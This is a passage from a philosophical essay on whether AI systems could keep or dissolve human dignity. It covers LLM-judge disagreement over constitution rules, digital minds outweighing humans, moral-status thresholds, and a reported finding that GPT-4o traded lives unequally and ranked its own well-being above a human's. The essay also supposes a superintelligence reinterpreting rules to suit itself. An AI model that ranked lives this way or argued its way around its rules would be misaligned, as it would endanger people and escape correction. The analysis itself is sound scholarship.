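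For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The most disputed rule required the answer to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The judges disagreed on it in 94% of conversations, and its average score was 0.81. The rule against inhuman or degrading treatment was among the least disputed, with all five judges agreeing on it in 76% of conversations.

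Judging by the wording, much of the disagreement probably arose because judges differed on whether the rule applied at all, rather than because models do not know what equality is. Most people who talk to a chatbot want help with an email or some code. A good answer about an email neither clearly recognises a right to equality nor denies one, so one judge may count it as a breach while another thinks there was nothing to breach.

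Telling the judges how to read the rules usually reduced their disagreement. The researchers wrote twelve instructions based on the principles that American judges use to interpret statutes, such as keeping to the literal words or favouring whatever serves the rule's purpose. When all five judges treated anything missing from a rule's list as deliberately excluded, average disagreement fell from 0.81 to 0.55 for the equality rule and from 0.64 to 0.43 for a rule about preferring human control. But an instruction not to stretch a rule to cases it did not cover slightly raised disagreement about human control, to 0.67, and no single method of reading worked for every rule.

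Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. Here the researchers had one judge model read each rule in the twelve different ways. They trained a smaller model to propose new wordings, rewarding it when the twelve readings agreed and penalizing it for straying far from the original text. The table gives the average disagreement over 5,000 conversations for the five rules they rewrote.

| Original rule, shortened | Best revision, shortened | Before | After |
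|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty and inhuman or degrading treatment | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, family, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression, religion and similar rights | Include nothing that violates them | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
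| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The vague words caused little of the disagreement about the first rule. Disagreement fell by 90% after a revision that left "inhuman" and "degrading" undefined but changed the duty from opposing torture to not promoting it. Under the old duty, the judge had to wonder whether the rule applied to an answer about an email, which does not oppose torture. The revision removed that doubt because such an answer plainly does not promote torture.

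The new rule also requires less. Suppose a user mentions that his maid sleeps on the kitchen floor and that he keeps her passport locked away, and asks for a weekly cleaning schedule. A model that supplies only the schedule has arguably promoted nothing, so it may comply with the revised rule without opposing how the maid is treated. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change of meaning in this one, but He and colleagues acknowledge that a duty to speak against something differs from a duty not to endorse it. That difference could matter more to the maid than any borderline case of "degrading".

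Another rewriting method shows the risk of pursuing agreement for its own sake. A model given only difficult examples and a request for clearer wording turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song, but the human checkers rejected the revision, and the researchers concluded that people should review any rules that such a process produces.

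These experiments provide little evidence about whether a vague standard makes an agent think, because the judges had to answer yes or no without explanation. Waldron's argument concerns an agent who works through why a prisoner is cold. A fairer test would let each model reason first and compare its verdicts with those of people who had thought about the same cases. The judges' agreement also doesn't show that they were right, since five judges can make the same mistake.

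The judges were also much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the scores do not show how often those models would disagree, let alone how a superintelligence would read "degrading". Greater ability might help it see what a rule is for, and so avoid mistakes like the one in the lift. It might equally help it construct a respectable argument for whatever it already wanted to do. Waldron called Bybee an intelligent man whose mistakes were obvious, and believed he had made them to give the White House the impression that the law left more room for inflicting pain than a casual reader of the statute would think. Disagreement among a panel of judges at least shows that a rule is unclear, but a single superintelligence could misread the rule the same way every time.

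### Can decided cases fill the gap?

Two papers from 2026 argue that better wording will never be enough. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on a study in which Maarten Buyl and colleagues sorted the comparisons that companies use to train models. Sometimes every relevant principle favoured the same answer, but in a large share of comparisons the principles conflicted or none favoured either answer. If a user asks what is wrong with a poem she has written for her mother's funeral, honesty may favour one reply and kindness another. Whoever labels the better reply has to choose, and the label does not record why. Buyl's team also found that labellers sometimes disagreed even when all the principles agreed.

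Razeghi concludes that a company can publish a list of principles while its labellers quietly decide which of them count. He wants developers to record the reasons for such choices, as judges do, so that outsiders can examine them. He also warns against relying on tests in which a model chooses between two ready-made answers. In real use, the model writes its own answer and may ask a question or refuse, which the test doesn't allow. The test becomes a weaker guarantee of the model's behaviour as the ready-made answers differ more from what the model would write.

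A record of reasons starts to look like case law. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares AI models to judges, who work with general principles and earlier decisions. Judges use the principles to see what earlier cases have in common, and they use the cases to see what the principles mean in practice. Caputo thinks AI developers should combine the two in the same way. In the maid's case, a ruling that an adviser must speak up when he learns that an employer has locked away a servant's passport would settle the matter better than either version of the rule on torture and slavery.

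Waldron had already seen a difficulty with this in human rights law. The European Court has built up a long list of decisions on matters such as shackles and overcrowding, and has cited a guideline of seven square metres of cell for each prisoner. He thinks the list is good and usable, but lawyers who have one tend to look up the answer and stop asking what "degrading" means. When they meet a practice that no court has considered, they need the original standard to decide which similarities to past cases matter.

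An AI that people use for new purposes will often encounter practices that no court has ruled on. A superintelligence would also create some of them by inventing new ways of treating people. It would then have to decide which earlier cases these practices resembled, and unless someone could overrule it, its own interpretation would determine what it was allowed to do.

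## Would more precise principles protect humans less?

Developers who find "dignity" too unclear to train a machine on could use a more exact principle instead. Four common candidates are: respect for autonomy, which Macklin favoured; equal consideration of interests, which gives similar interests the same weight, whoever has them; maximising total welfare; and graded moral status, which gives a being more weight the greater its mental capacities. Patients who cannot choose already fare badly under some of these principles. Healthy adults do well enough under all four, as long as nobody much more capable exists.

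### Nozick's higher beings

*Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from the American philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, describes a position he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". A laboratory that follows it may kill a mouse if others gain more than the mouse loses, but it may not kill a person for anyone's benefit. Many people believe something like this. Elsewhere in the book, Nozick asks what entitles people to the better treatment. He wonders whether, if the answer is intelligence, beings more intelligent than humans would have to limit how they treat humans at all.

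He imagines three ranks of beings. It is never permissible to sacrifice a being of the top rank for anyone else. It is permissible to sacrifice a being of the middle rank, but only for something above it, and a being of the bottom rank for its equals too. People assume that they belong to the top rank, but human life would be much the same if they belonged to the middle one. Humans would still have to respect one another, and they would notice the difference only if something above them arrived.

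A being with a lower moral rank can still be owed some protection. Nozick thinks it would be wrong to snap your fingers to music if you knew that this would somehow kill 10,000 contented cows. He also imagines a man who likes swinging a baseball bat but can only do it where a cow's head is in the way. The man could touch his toes instead, with a little less pleasure, and Nozick doubts that the extra pleasure justifies smashing the cow's skull. He concludes that Americans should not eat meat merely for the taste.

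But this protection only holds if the batter's pleasure is small. Nozick also invented the "utility monster", a being that gains enormously more from each sacrifice than its victims lose. If the batter enjoyed his swing a million times more than any human enjoys anything, someone who only weighed gains against losses would have to let him swing, even at a human.

### What each principle protects

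The table gives the scope, content and strength of the protection that each principle offers a healthy adult in a world that also contains beings more capable than humans.

| Principle | Scope | Content | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | Anyone able to make the decision in question | No interference with people's own decisions | High, but only over what is theirs to decide |
| Equal consideration of interests | Every being with interests | No discounting an interest because of whose it is | Low, if stronger or more numerous interests can outweigh it |
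| Maximising total welfare | Every being that can fare well or badly | Rules out no particular act | None against a larger total |
| Graded moral status | Every being with the relevant capacities, by degree | Depends on the being's level | Weaker against beings of higher status |

All four principles cover healthy humans, so scope is not the main problem. Autonomy comes closest to an exception because it protects only people who are able to decide, and that ability depends on the decision. Under the English legal test, a man may be able to refuse an amputation but unable to decide on a complicated investment his bank offers him. If AI systems ran the economy through contracts that no human could understand, they could apply the same test honestly and find that no human was able to accept or refuse one.

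*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a political version of this danger. Adults already keep children from voting and set up institutions that some cognitively disabled people cannot understand. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might claim the same right to introduce arrangements that shut ordinary humans out. They might still look after humans well, as good parents look after children, but respect for autonomy would no longer protect the humans.

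Equal consideration has a different weakness, because treating everyone's interests equally can still favor beings whose interests are stronger. The opening chapter of *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) describes the utilitarian Peter Singer's version, in which the most important interests are enjoyment and the avoidance of suffering. Some animals can enjoy and suffer more than some severely impaired humans, so Singer's principle can put those animals first. By the same reasoning, a being that could suffer far more than a healthy adult would come before that adult.

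### Digital minds with stronger claims

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that something like Nozick's monster could exist. They call a being that gets superhuman well-being from resources a super-beneficiary, and a being with superhuman moral status a super-patient. A conscious computer program could become a super-beneficiary in several ways. It could cost far less to keep alive than a human body and run thousands of times faster, fitting centuries of experience into a few months.

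An AI might also feel more pleasure than a human can. Intense pain helped animals survive, since a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers could design a mind whose pleasures were as strong as the worst human pains. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious. If it couldn't, these claims about its pleasure and pain would be wrong, although on some theories it could still have interests.

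Shulman and Bostrom point to a similar problem in ordinary welfare policy, which concerns people who reject utilitarianism too. Governments might pay everyone a basic income once AI has taken most jobs. If digital minds had an equal claim to it and could copy themselves quickly, an equal payment would soon fall below what a human needs to live. If officials instead spent the money where it did the most good, they might fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

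### A thousand people and one power station

A hypothetical town of 1,000 adults gets all its energy from one power station. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, or 120 for a month. At that ratio, the station could support 120,000 digital minds instead of the town. If a month of life is worth one unit of welfare to each human and two to each digital mind, the humans have a total of 1,000 units a month, and the digital minds would have 240,000.

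Anyone who wants to maximise total welfare has to give the station to the digital minds. There are so many of them that the higher welfare of each one makes little difference to the result. The humans would come out ahead only if a month were worth less than 1/120 of a unit to each mind. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related criticism that Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals who do better than any human, but then count rapid copying as a way to create them. Copying can produce a group that outweighs the town even if each member's welfare is quite ordinary.

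On the total view, it also doesn't matter whether the minds exist yet. The townspeople would have to give up their power and their lives for minds that nobody has built. One way to resist this is to hold, with the philosopher Jan Narveson, that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Shulman and Bostrom reply that, on a strict version of this view, nobody would have a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations either. A weaker version, which gives existing people extra weight but not complete priority, avoids that result, but it helps the town only if it favors existing people by more than 240 to one.

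Equal consideration of interests gives the humans more hope at first. An unbuilt mind has no interests, so on one reading the town keeps the station until a digital mind exists. Once 120,000 digital minds exist, the answer depends on how a judge combines their interests with the humans'. If she adds up the interests, the humans lose even when each mind counts for only as much as each person. If she divides the energy equally among all 121,000, each human gets less than six hours' worth a month, while each digital mind gets more than 99% of what it needs. If she draws one name and gives the station to that individual's group, the humans have one chance in 121.

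Respect for autonomy protects people's control over what is theirs, so the outcome depends on who owns the station, which the principle doesn't settle. If the townspeople own it, they may refuse to sell, however many minds want the power. If everyone owns it in common and they vote, the humans lose 120,000 to 1,000.

Graded status makes little difference when digital minds are numerous enough to win without it. If each one's welfare counts ten times as much, the totals are 2,400,000 to 1,000 instead of 240,000 to 1,000. Status matters more if there is only one digital mind and it needs the whole station. Its two units of welfare count for far less than the town's 1,000, but if its status multiplies them by more than 500, this single super-patient could outweigh a thousand people.

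Dignity rules out clearing the town to make room for better minds, because that would treat the townspeople as replaceable. But the minds may have dignity too. Kant attributed dignity to all rational beings, and *A framework for the ethical assessment of chimeric animal research* describes it as a limit on cost-benefit calculation and bases it on capacities that nonhumans could have. If two groups with equal dignity need the same power, dignity alone doesn't settle which should go without. If the duty not to kill comes before the duty to rescue, as the German court assumed in the airliner case, whoever already depends on the power may keep it.

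| Principle | If nobody has built the minds | If both groups exist | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | The owners choose | The owners choose | Who owns the station |
| Equal consideration of interests | Humans, if only existing beings have interests | Digital minds, if interests add up | How interests combine |
| Maximising total welfare | Digital minds | Digital minds | Welfare adds up across individuals |
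| Graded moral status | Depends on whether possible beings count | Digital minds, if weighted welfare adds up | How fast status rises with capacity |
| Dignity, with killing worse than not rescuing | Humans | Whoever already lives on the power | Nobody may trade one person for others |

Shulman and Bostrom would rather avoid making humans and super-beneficiaries compete for resources. They compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. On the total view, the third policy is almost as good as the second. Humans might also find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world much richer.

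The bargain depends on that growth. In the town, 0.01% of the station's power would meet only a tenth of one person's survival needs. If the station were 10,000 times larger, the same share would support all 1,000 people, and the rest would run about 1.2 billion digital minds. But anyone maximising total welfare would still have a reason to break the bargain later, since the humans' share could run another 120,000 minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to keep the bargain, and ask whether it is wrong to engineer someone's wishes this way. In effect, they are looking for a limit that holds even when breaking it would do more good.

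### Could anyone rank above a person?

The power station example leaves out the worst possibility for humans, that more capable beings might be entitled to kill or experiment on them, as well as outbid them for energy. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that beings with such a higher moral status are possible and that people should not create them.

He is arguing against the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who holds that everyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status. On Buchanan's view, someone who reasoned twice as well as Einstein would be an enhanced person, not something more than a person. Buchanan also finds the claim that there could be a higher status unconvincing until its defenders describe what would confer it.

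Jeff McMahan argues that inviolability comes in degrees, so a being could have a higher status than persons even though persons are already supposed to be inviolable. In *Cognitive disability and cognitive enhancement*, McMahan (2009) uses the possibility of genetic enhancement to understand what makes humans inviolable. As Agar reports the argument, most people accept that in an extreme emergency it could be right to sacrifice a few nuclear plant workers to stop the reactor from destroying a town. There must then be some number of innocent lives that would justify sacrificing one innocent person. It would still be wrong to sacrifice a being of higher status to save that many humans.

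Agar responds to Buchanan's threshold by distinguishing strong thresholds from weak ones. Above a strong threshold, no improvement changes status, while above a weak one, large improvements may change it but moderate ones don't. A language school uses a weak threshold when it puts students with somewhat different abilities in the same intermediate Spanish class but moves those who improve enough to the advanced class. If personhood is a weak threshold, all humans have the same status, but there may be a higher one.

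Agar cannot say what the advanced class would study. He argues that we should expect this, because anyone who understood the higher form of reasoning well enough to describe it would already be capable of it. His argument for a higher moral status is inductive. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more. Since reasoning can improve without limit, he argues, it would be surprising if no status were higher than that of persons.

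This induction is weak. Sheep differ from rocks because they can feel, and persons differ from sheep because they can give and answer reasons. Each step came with a new capacity, but Agar's evidence for another step is mostly that an existing capacity could increase. His explanation of why humans cannot describe the new capacity would apply equally well if no such capacity existed. Still, the argument shows that nobody can rule out a higher status by pointing to how clever humans are.

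Agar is more persuasive about what would follow. People kill animals for benefits as well as in emergencies. For example, they run painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. He calls such cases "supreme opportunities". It would be wrong to run these experiments on a human, however useful the results. If that is because humans can reason, they would still be protected after superior beings arrived. But if it is because humans have the highest status of anyone involved, they would lose that protection when those beings arrived, although nothing about humans had changed.

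In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Thomas Douglas (2012) accepts that higher status is possible but denies that it would therefore be wrong to create beings who have it. They might, for instance, cure diseases that kill far more people than they would ever sacrifice. Agar answers that lower status does more to limit harm than to secure benefits. Research on monkeys may produce a treatment for Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for it.

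Humans could lose out even if nobody knew whether any being had a higher moral status. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* describes a rescuer who can save either a human or a cognitively superior being, whose status might be higher than the human's or the same. The chapter concludes that the rescuer should save the superior being, because saving the human might be wrong and saving the superior being could not be. If every rescuer reasons this way, no human will ever be saved first, even though the choice looks like a harmless tie-break in a single rescue. The possibility of higher status would then disadvantage humans nearly as much as actual higher status. The argument also assumes that treating equals as unequal is never wrong in itself.

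### Why a threshold stops the ranking

John Rawls used a circle to explain how people can be equal although their abilities differ. Every point inside a circle is equally inside it, however near it is to the centre. In the same way, everyone who can understand and follow moral reasons well enough has the same status, even if some are better at it than others. If personhood works like this, a superintelligence wouldn't have a higher status than a human being, even if it were better at moral reasoning.

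A threshold prevents ranking by keeping the digital mind's multiplier at one, so a single mind can no longer outweigh the town just by being more intelligent. But the ordinary claims of 120,000 digital minds could still add up to outweigh the town's. To protect the town against them, the status must also include a rule against sacrificing one person for the greater good of others.

Singer and the philosopher Richard Arneson object that any such threshold is arbitrary. If reasoning ability gives people their status, it is hard to see why having more of it should not raise that status. A man near the threshold would lose his status as a person if he lost enough ability to fall below it, yet gaining the same amount would not raise his status at all. The threshold's position also looks suspiciously convenient, since the humans who set it put themselves just above it and every other known animal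 below.

Part of this objection has a good answer. Anyone who can understand reasons can be offered them, and others may not simply steer a person who can refuse for reasons of his own. Having these abilities matters in a way that being slightly quicker in argument does not. But this better explains why there should be a line near the point where people gain these abilities than why there should be no second line far above it.

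Ian Carter, a political philosopher, defends the threshold by asking what respect involves. He argues that respecting people means declining to measure their capacities once they have enough of them. He calls this opacity respect, because the observer does not look inside the person. For example, an election official checks that a voter is on the register but doesn't test her understanding of the budget. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, accepts that people who share the property of meeting the threshold still have unequal abilities. He argues that their moral and political status should depend on the shared property and not directly on those abilities.

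Taken literally, this would stop teachers from marking exams. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, therefore distinguishes a narrow account, on which only the state has to treat citizens as opaque, from a wider one, on which individuals also owe each other opacity about their most basic capacities as agents. Under either account, a teacher may find that a pupil is bad at algebra, but on the wider account she may not conclude that he is less of a person.

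Carter's reply would require a superintelligence to disregard how badly humans reason when it decides their standing. It could hardly avoid noticing their poor reasoning, but it could set this aside, as a judge ignores evidence that she has ruled inadmissible. The reply works less well against a machine that sets the threshold above human level, because people owe opacity only to those who have already met the threshold, and someone has to decide what counts as meeting it.

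### Exchange rates between lives

Some researchers have tested whether AI models already rank people. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that large language models develop coherent value systems that no one designed. It also estimates how these models trade some human lives against others.

The researchers repeatedly made models choose between two outcomes described in words. They gave each outcome a number, its utility, so that the differences between utilities predicted how often the model chose one outcome over the other. To get exchange rates, they varied the quantity, for example the number of people saved in a particular country. They assumed that the utility of saving *N* people is *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *a* measures how strongly utility depends on the number saved and *b* measures how much the model favours that group. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives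 at which the utilities are equal. For GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The model's own well-being also had a higher utility than that of a middle-class American.

Nobody had told GPT-4o to value lives unequally, so the result is disturbing, but the size of the ratio is less certain than it looks. A model forced to pick one of two answers cannot reply that the lives are worth the same, so a slight habit in its choices may look like a preference. The formula can also magnify a small preference. If *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*a*. A difference of 0.23 in *b* gives a rate of about 1.3 to one if *a* is 1, but ten to one if *a* is 0.1. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives will therefore seem to hold extreme views about nationality.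 Choices in a questionnaire are also weak evidence of what a model would do if it controlled an ambulance service, and GPT-4o is no guide to the models of late 2026.

Developers might correct such a model by making every exchange rate one to one. That would satisfy the principle of equal consideration of interests and be a great improvement for Americans, but Kant would object to having an exchange rate at all. The surgeon who kills one patient to save five others may value all six lives equally. Similarly, a model can value people of all nationalities equally and still lack a rule against such trades.

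### What exact rights can do

A precise principle can still protect the town. "Nobody may cut off the power that a living human being needs to survive, unless that person agrees" is more precise than any of the four principles, and it protects the town from 120 million digital minds as firmly as from one. It has a definite scope and content, and the greater good does not outweigh it. The four principles endanger the town because they require comparing humans with other beings or adding up the results, and a vague principle that required the same would be no safer.

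A precise right can also protect people better than an appeal to dignity. Canadian claimants gained when the Supreme Court stopped requiring them to prove an injury to their dignity. In the town, a right to electricity would let a resident object as soon as her lights went out, without showing that anyone had insulted her.

Some useful rules would not need to favour humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely limit this, perhaps by making parents first set aside enough money to support each child. If people could make adult copies of themselves, each person might have to share one vote with all his copies. Rules that would be fair for humans with these powers may also be fair for digital minds with the same powers. If the 120,000 minds were all copies of 100 originals, they would share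 100 votes, against the town's 1,000.

Dignity can be enforced against a person's own wishes, a danger that the exact right avoids. French judges used dignity to take away Manuel Wackenheim's job, though he did not think it diminished his worth. A powerful machine with the same idea of dignity could do this to everyone. It might stop people from boxing, begging or working as servants, and treat their protests as proof that they did not understand their own worth. The right to electricity includes the words "unless that person agrees", so a resident who wants to leave the grid and live in the woods may do so.

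However, if the 120,000 minds are already running and can suffer, a strict right that reserves the station for 1,000 humans may leave every one of those minds without power. If the minds have the same right, it is impossible to respect everyone's, and the dispute about whose claim is stronger begins again. Nozick remarks that an existing person has claims even against those who created him in order to violate them, and the same would be true of a digital mind that was a person. The townspeople can keep their power without wronging anybody only if they settle how many minds the station can support before anyone switches the minds on.

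## Would a superintelligence that cared about moral truth keep dignity or replace it?

An exact right protects the town only while someone can enforce it against whoever runs the power station. If a superintelligence runs the station, its view of right and wrong may matter more than anything the townspeople have written down. Argument alone has the best chance of persuading it to respect dignity if there are moral truths and it wants to act on them, though people dispute both assumptions. Even then, it might give up dignity because it took morality seriously.

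### The dissolution argument

1. So far as ethics is a matter of thinking well, a superintelligence would be better at it than any human.
2. It would therefore reason with the most accurate moral concepts there are.
3. Those concepts are precise, and vague human ones such as dignity are not among them.
4. The AI would therefore translate "dignity" into precise principles and act on those instead.
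5. The precise principles might leave out protections that people had relied on dignity to provide.

Only parts of this argument come from published authors. Step 1 follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006) that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, insofar as ethics is a cognitive pursuit. Step 3 extends Macklin's and Pinker's complaints from medical ethics to all of morality.

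Step 4 resembles a problem in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness has to express it as a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes. Bostrom adds that justice, freedom or human rights would raise similar issues. But in his example a human translates the word because the computer needs a formula, whereas in the dissolution argument the AI translates it because it expects to improve on the original. Bostrom also warns that humans might lose everything to an AI pursuing moral truth, as in step 5, though the danger he describes comes from what morality might require, not from the translation of a word. Step 2 and the argument as a whole are a reconstruction.

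A superintelligence that thought better than we do would not necessarily replace dignity with a more accurate concept. A chemist who knows how boiling points vary with pressure still tells her son that the kettle is boiling. An AI could likewise keep a precise theory for hard cases and use "dignity" in ordinary ones, or when it explains itself to people. But its use of the word would offer little reassurance if it dropped the word whenever its theory gave a different answer. The theory behind the word would need to protect the same people from the same things.

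### Water, witches and jade

Replacing a rough concept with an exact one doesn't have to eliminate the thing it named. The discovery that water is H₂O, for example, did not show that water doesn't exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* entry notes that the concepts of water and H₂O plausibly apply to exactly the same stuff, although neither contains the other, so a child can know what water is without knowing any chemistry. If an AI found a principle that matched dignity in this way, which philosophers call reduction, every violation of dignity would also violate the principle, and humans would lose only a word.

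Elimination is different, as the example of witchcraft shows. Seventeenth-century judges tried women as witches, but later generations found other explanations for the dead cattle and failed harvests. They concluded that witches had never existed, rather than that witches were really unlucky neighbours, because nobody had the powers that made someone a witch.

Whether a new theory reduces or eliminates something depends on how many of the central beliefs about it survive. The central beliefs about dignity are that every human being has it, that nobody can lose it, and that it forbids some ways of treating people even when others would benefit. An AI that found a moral law with these features would have explained dignity. An AI that concluded that humans matter in proportion to the pleasure they can feel would have eliminated it, even if it kept using the word.

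A superintelligence might also revise dignity rather than keep or replace it, and the revision would not obviously be a bad one. Jewellers thought jade was one stone until nineteenth-century chemists found that it was two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. An AI might similarly find that people had used "dignity" for two claims, one against being sacrificed and one against being degraded, and that these covered slightly different beings. An infant who will never be conscious might have a claim that nurses not mock her, but no claim to more months on a ventilator.

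Vagueness alone does not explain why a translation would drop protections. If the AI translated "dignity" as "respect for autonomy", noticed that the infant has no autonomy, and concluded that the nurses may mock her, a careful reasoner would doubt the translation. A chemist who had defined water as any clear liquid would likewise doubt that definition on finding that it included alcohol. To stand by its conclusion, the AI would need an independent reason to think people had been wrong about the infant, and the dissolution argument contains none.

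### Is dignity only a signal?

Pinker's theory of dignity might provide such a reason. In The New Republic, he calls dignity "a phenomenon of human perception". He argues that composure, cleanliness, maturity, attractiveness and control of the body lead an observer to ascribe worth to someone and want to respect them, much as converging lines in a drawing make a viewer see depth. This would be a debunking explanation, one that explains a belief without assuming it is true. An AI that accepted it might treat dignity like an optical illusion, correcting for it rather than being guided by it.

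The explanation accounts well for a dignified bearing but not for inherent dignity, as Pinker's own comparison shows. Converging lines on paper can mislead people about depth only because depth exists and such lines often indicate it. Pinker thinks the signals of dignity matter less than respect for the person. He worries that people will admire a dictator for his medals and overlook the merit of a refugee who has lost every sign of dignity. But a refugee need not have earned anything to deserve respect. Anyone who thinks she deserves it regardless of her appearance or merits already believes in something close to inherent dignity.

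If an AI rejected every moral belief that had a psychological explanation, it would have no moral beliefs left to act on, so a critic can't debunk inherent dignity just by explaining why people believe in it. Perhaps people believe in equal human worth because sympathy helped their ancestors cooperate, or because the Second World War horrified them. But people also have evolved reasons to think that pain is bad and that nobody should boss them about. Public Discourse makes a similar point about Pinker's claim that people trade dignity away. Soldiers give up autonomy when they enlist, and lawyers give up some freedom of speech to keep their clients' secrets, but nobody infers that autonomy is trivial.

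The AI could still suspect that people who say only humans have dignity are favouring themselves, as they may be when they set the threshold for personhood. This suspicion counts much less against the claim that each human has dignity, since a man who exaggerates his family's importance may still be right that nobody should kill his daughter.

### Can anyone translate "degrading"?

Some philosophers think that certain moral words cannot be translated at all. Bernard Williams called ideas such as courage, treachery and brutality "thick concepts" because they both describe an action and evaluate it. "Good" and "wrong" are thin, because they evaluate without describing much. "Human dignity" is also rather thin, which is one reason both sides of the dispute over assisted dying can use it. But people need thick words, such as "degrading", "humiliating" and "contemptuous", to say what violates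 dignity.

John McDowell argued that nobody can separate the description in a thick concept from the evaluation. He rejected the view that a word such as "chaste" has a descriptive part, which determines what it applies to, plus an added attitude of approval. If that view were correct, an outsider with no idea why anyone valued chastity could learn the descriptive part and predict which new acts the community would call chaste. McDowell thought no outsider could do this, because he held that chaste acts have nothing in common that someone could see without at least imagining the community's point of view. Philosophers call this feature shapelessness. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) sets out to clarify the view that thick concepts are irreducibly thick.

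The argument is plausible for "degrading". A guard degrades a prisoner by making him bark, a manager degrades a clerk by making him apologise on his knees, and care workers degrade a man with dementia by filming him in a baby's bonnet. It is hard to think of a physical description that covers all three but excludes an actor who barks on stage. If there is none, an AI that relied on a physical description would eventually permit something degrading.

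R. M. Hare replied that an outsider could learn to predict how people use a thick word by noticing how new cases resemble old ones. People already use such words without sharing the attitude they express, for instance when they put "chaste" in scare quotes. A superintelligence that had read everything written about humiliation would be a far better observer than any anthropologist, so McDowell's claim that no outsider could succeed is less secure when applied to it. But it might succeed only by imagining why humiliation matters to people, which is what McDowell says an outsider would have to do. His argument also assumes that the outsider is indifferent, and an AI that cares about morality is not.

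McDowell's argument also has a limit that matters more here, which is that it only rules out translating a thick concept into purely descriptive terms. "Respect people's autonomy" and "give equal interests equal weight" are not purely descriptive, so the argument leaves open whether an AI could translate dignity into them. It is a greater obstacle to translating dignity into a principle such as "produce as much pleasure as possible", or into any utility function that a programmer has to write in terms a computer can measure.

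Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka have proposed translations that keep the evaluation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they take "just" to mean roughly that something is good because of certain features it has as a distribution, without listing them. On the same pattern, "degrading" might mean that an act is wrong because of something it expresses about the victim's standing. This translation might lose nothing, but it keeps the original word's protection by keeping most of its vagueness, since whoever uses it still has to judge which expressions count.

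Williams came closer to the dissolution argument. He imagined a very traditional society whose members use only thick concepts and never ask whether these are good ways of judging people. Allan Gibbard invented the word "gopa" for one of their terms of praise. A woman in this society may know that an act is gopa, but if she starts to ask whether gopa acts are really good, she may stop thinking in those terms and lose that knowledge. Williams concluded that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. A superintelligence would reflect more than anyone ever has. It might see that the nurses' jokes over the infant improve morale without reducing welfare, and no longer see anything degrading in them.

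Still, people have argued about dignity for two centuries without losing the ability to recognise contempt. Some philosophers also hold that nobody can understand a word like "gopa" without already understanding "good". If they are right, asking whether gopa acts are good would not make anyone lose the concept. Williams is also hard to cite in support here, because he denied that ethical opinions could be true independently of people's perspectives, and the superintelligence is supposed to be looking for truths of that kind.

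Some thick concepts deserve to disappear. Many people no longer judge women by their chastity, and they don't regret the loss. If "degrading" can't be translated into other terms, an AI would lose something by giving it up, but it would still have to decide whether the concept was worth keeping.

### If morality itself is vague

The dissolution argument assumes that the most accurate moral concepts are precise. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, gives reasons to doubt this. In her example, Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a city park. He may look away for one second, but not for five minutes. It is hard to believe there is an exact second at which looking away becomes wrong. Schoenfield argues that if moral truths are necessary and do not depend on how people think or talk, this vagueness belongs to morality itself and not to language or human ignorance.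 It would remain even for someone who knew everything and spoke a perfect language.

Schoenfield reaches this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Suppose the vagueness came only from language, and another community used "permissible" a little more generously than we do, applying it to looking away for fifty seconds. If the word's meaning shifts with usage, a couple agonising over an abortion at 150 days could settle whether it was permissible by surveying how their neighbours talk, which Schoenfield finds absurd. If the meaning doesn't shift, something other than usage must fix it. If that something picks out one exact property, the word isn't vague after all. If it leaves several properties tied, even perfect agreement among speakers wouldn't break the tie, so the vagueness would lie in the world.

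A defender of the linguistic view can reply that the survey would not help the couple either, because if the word really is unsettled at 150 days, the survey will only show that it is. This reply weakens the example, but it does not explain how a mere habit of speech could affect what the couple are permitted to do.

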